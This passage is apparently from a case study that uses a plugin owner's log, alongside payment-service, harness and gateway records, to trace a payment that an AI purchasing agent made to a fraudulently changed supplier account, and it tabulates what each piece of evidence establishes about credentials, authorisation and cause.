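The owner now hands over its log. At 10:02:12 the plugin looked up the supplier and got the account ending in 3306. The history of that supplier's record shows that nine days earlier, someone using a support worker's login had replaced 8820 with 3306. A note beside the change refers to an email from the supplier, but the supplier denies sending one.

The plugin's owner wrote all of this, so the investigator has to ask whether the owner had a reason to lie. An entry such as "the customer's agent sent us this number" would have helped the owner, so it would have needed support from another source. The actual entry is more believable because it exposes the owner to a claim. The payment service also recorded a request for 3306 one second after the lookup, which confirms the last step. Nobody outside the owner's company has confirmed the change, and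 somebody may have stolen the support worker's login.

| Question | Without the plugin's log | With the plugin's log |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential was used? | Established: token 88213 at the plugin, and the owner's shared account at the payment service | Established: the same two |
| Which software made the call? | Established that the purchasing agent called the plugin; probable that the plugin called the payment service | Established for both calls |
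| Who authorised the payment? | Established that Ana asked for it and nobody gave the second signature; undetermined whether anyone approved account 3306 | Established that nobody at the firm approved account 3306; probable that a support worker at the plugin's owner accepted it |
| Whose instruction caused it? | Established that Ana's request started the payment; undetermined who caused it to go to 3306 | Probable that a forged email led to the change; undetermined who sent it |

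The firm should next request the email with its full technical headers and the login records for the support account. The headers could help the police trace the sender, and the login records would show whether the support worker was at the keyboard. The police may also be able to get the bank to name the account's owner, which the firm normally can't.

To recover the money, the firm can use the log to argue that the plugin's owner changed a supplier's bank details without checking them. Without the log, the firm would have to rely on a contract clause that makes the owner pay when the owner can't produce a complete entry.

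It makes much less difference to Ana. The harness and gateway logs both show that her request named the right invoice and that the agent's call contained no account number. Even if the plugin's owner never answers, the firm can establish that she didn't choose the account.
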